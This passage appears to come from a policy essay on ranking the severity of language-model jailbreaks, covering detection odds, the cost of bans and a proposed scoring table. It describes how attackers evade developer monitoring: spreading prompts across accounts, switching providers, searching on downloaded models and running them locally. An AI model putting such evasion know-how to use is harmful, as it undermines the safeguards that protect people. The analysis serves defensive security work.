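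If the developer notices each use of a jailbreak independently with probability d, the chance that n uses all go unnoticed is (1 − d)^n.

| Chance of noticing each use | 13 answers | 100 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 88% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

If each use of a jailbreak has a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker who wants 13 answers will probably get them all unnoticed, but one who wants 500 almost certainly won't. This counts against ranking by reusability, since the heaviest reuse would be the easiest to stop.

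Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of d. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards but doesn't say how often they catch anyone. The uses are also not independent, since a disguise that gets a request past the classifier may also get it past the monitoring. A developer that misses a well-disguised request once may therefore keep missing it.

#### Narrow jailbreaks are noisier

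Even if monitoring works well, narrow jailbreaks don't necessarily deserve more attention, because a reusable jailbreak may well be harder to detect for the same number of answers. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every answer will usually fail many times. At the 2.8% success rate in Gray Swan's contest, 100 answers would take about 3,600 attempts, while a reliable universal jailbreak would take little more than 100. Failed attempts are also easier to notice, because a classifier has blocked many of them.

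The same applies to software that searches for a new jailbreak by trying prompts on the live model. It saves the attacker time but sends the developer a stream of suspicious requests. An attacker who searches on a downloaded model instead avoids most of that exposure, provided the results transfer to the live one.

#### What a ban costs the attacker

Bans deter people only if new accounts are hard to get. If a new account takes an hour to set up and each answer carries a 1% chance of a ban, bans add an average of 0.01 hours per answer, which raises u only from 0.1 to 0.11. If an identity check made each new account take 50 hours, bans would add half an hour per answer, and u would be 0.6. CNAS lists identity-verified access as a possible response to a jailbreak, and based on this arithmetic, monitoring seems to need something similar to have much effect.

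Monitoring has other limits:

- A published prompt spreads its uses over many accounts, so no single account looks busy. The developer can search for the prompt's text, but only until people reword it.
- An attacker banned by one company can move to another. Companies would have to share information about banned users to prevent this, which raises obvious problems of privacy and mistaken identity.
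- Logs of dual-use requests may not separate criminals from security testers, and a developer that bans too readily will lose some of the people who report jailbreaks.
- The ban comes after the answer. The hackers that Anthropic described in November 2025 had already used Claude in their attacks.
- If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, there is no log for the developer to read and no account to ban.

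A developer can measure how visible a jailbreak is by having a tester use it repeatedly from an ordinary account without telling the monitoring team. If the team notices after three uses, the developer has some reason to lower the jailbreak's rank, unless those three answers could do serious harm. If the team still hasn't noticed after three hundred uses, the jailbreak should keep its rank, and the monitoring also needs fixing.

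### How the ranking should change

| Objection | What software security assumes | What holds for language models | Change to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One identifier refers to one flaw in one product or component | A jailbreak is a family of wordings with no agreed boundary | Score both the exact prompt and the widest confirmed family, and publish the rule for grouping |
| Automation | Reusing an exploit costs much less than writing a new one | Software may make a fresh jailbreak for each request at little cost | Rank the software that makes the jailbreaks, and ask how each reported prompt was made |
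| Single-answer harm | Damage grows with the number of systems attacked | One answer may be enough for a person who lacks only that, and nobody can take it back | Let the worst single answer set a minimum rank, then use breadth to order jailbreaks of similar danger |
| Visibility | The software's maker can't watch attacks on its customers' machines | The developer can log every use of a hosted model, but not of a downloaded one | Lower the rank only if a test shows that monitoring stops repeated use before it does serious harm |
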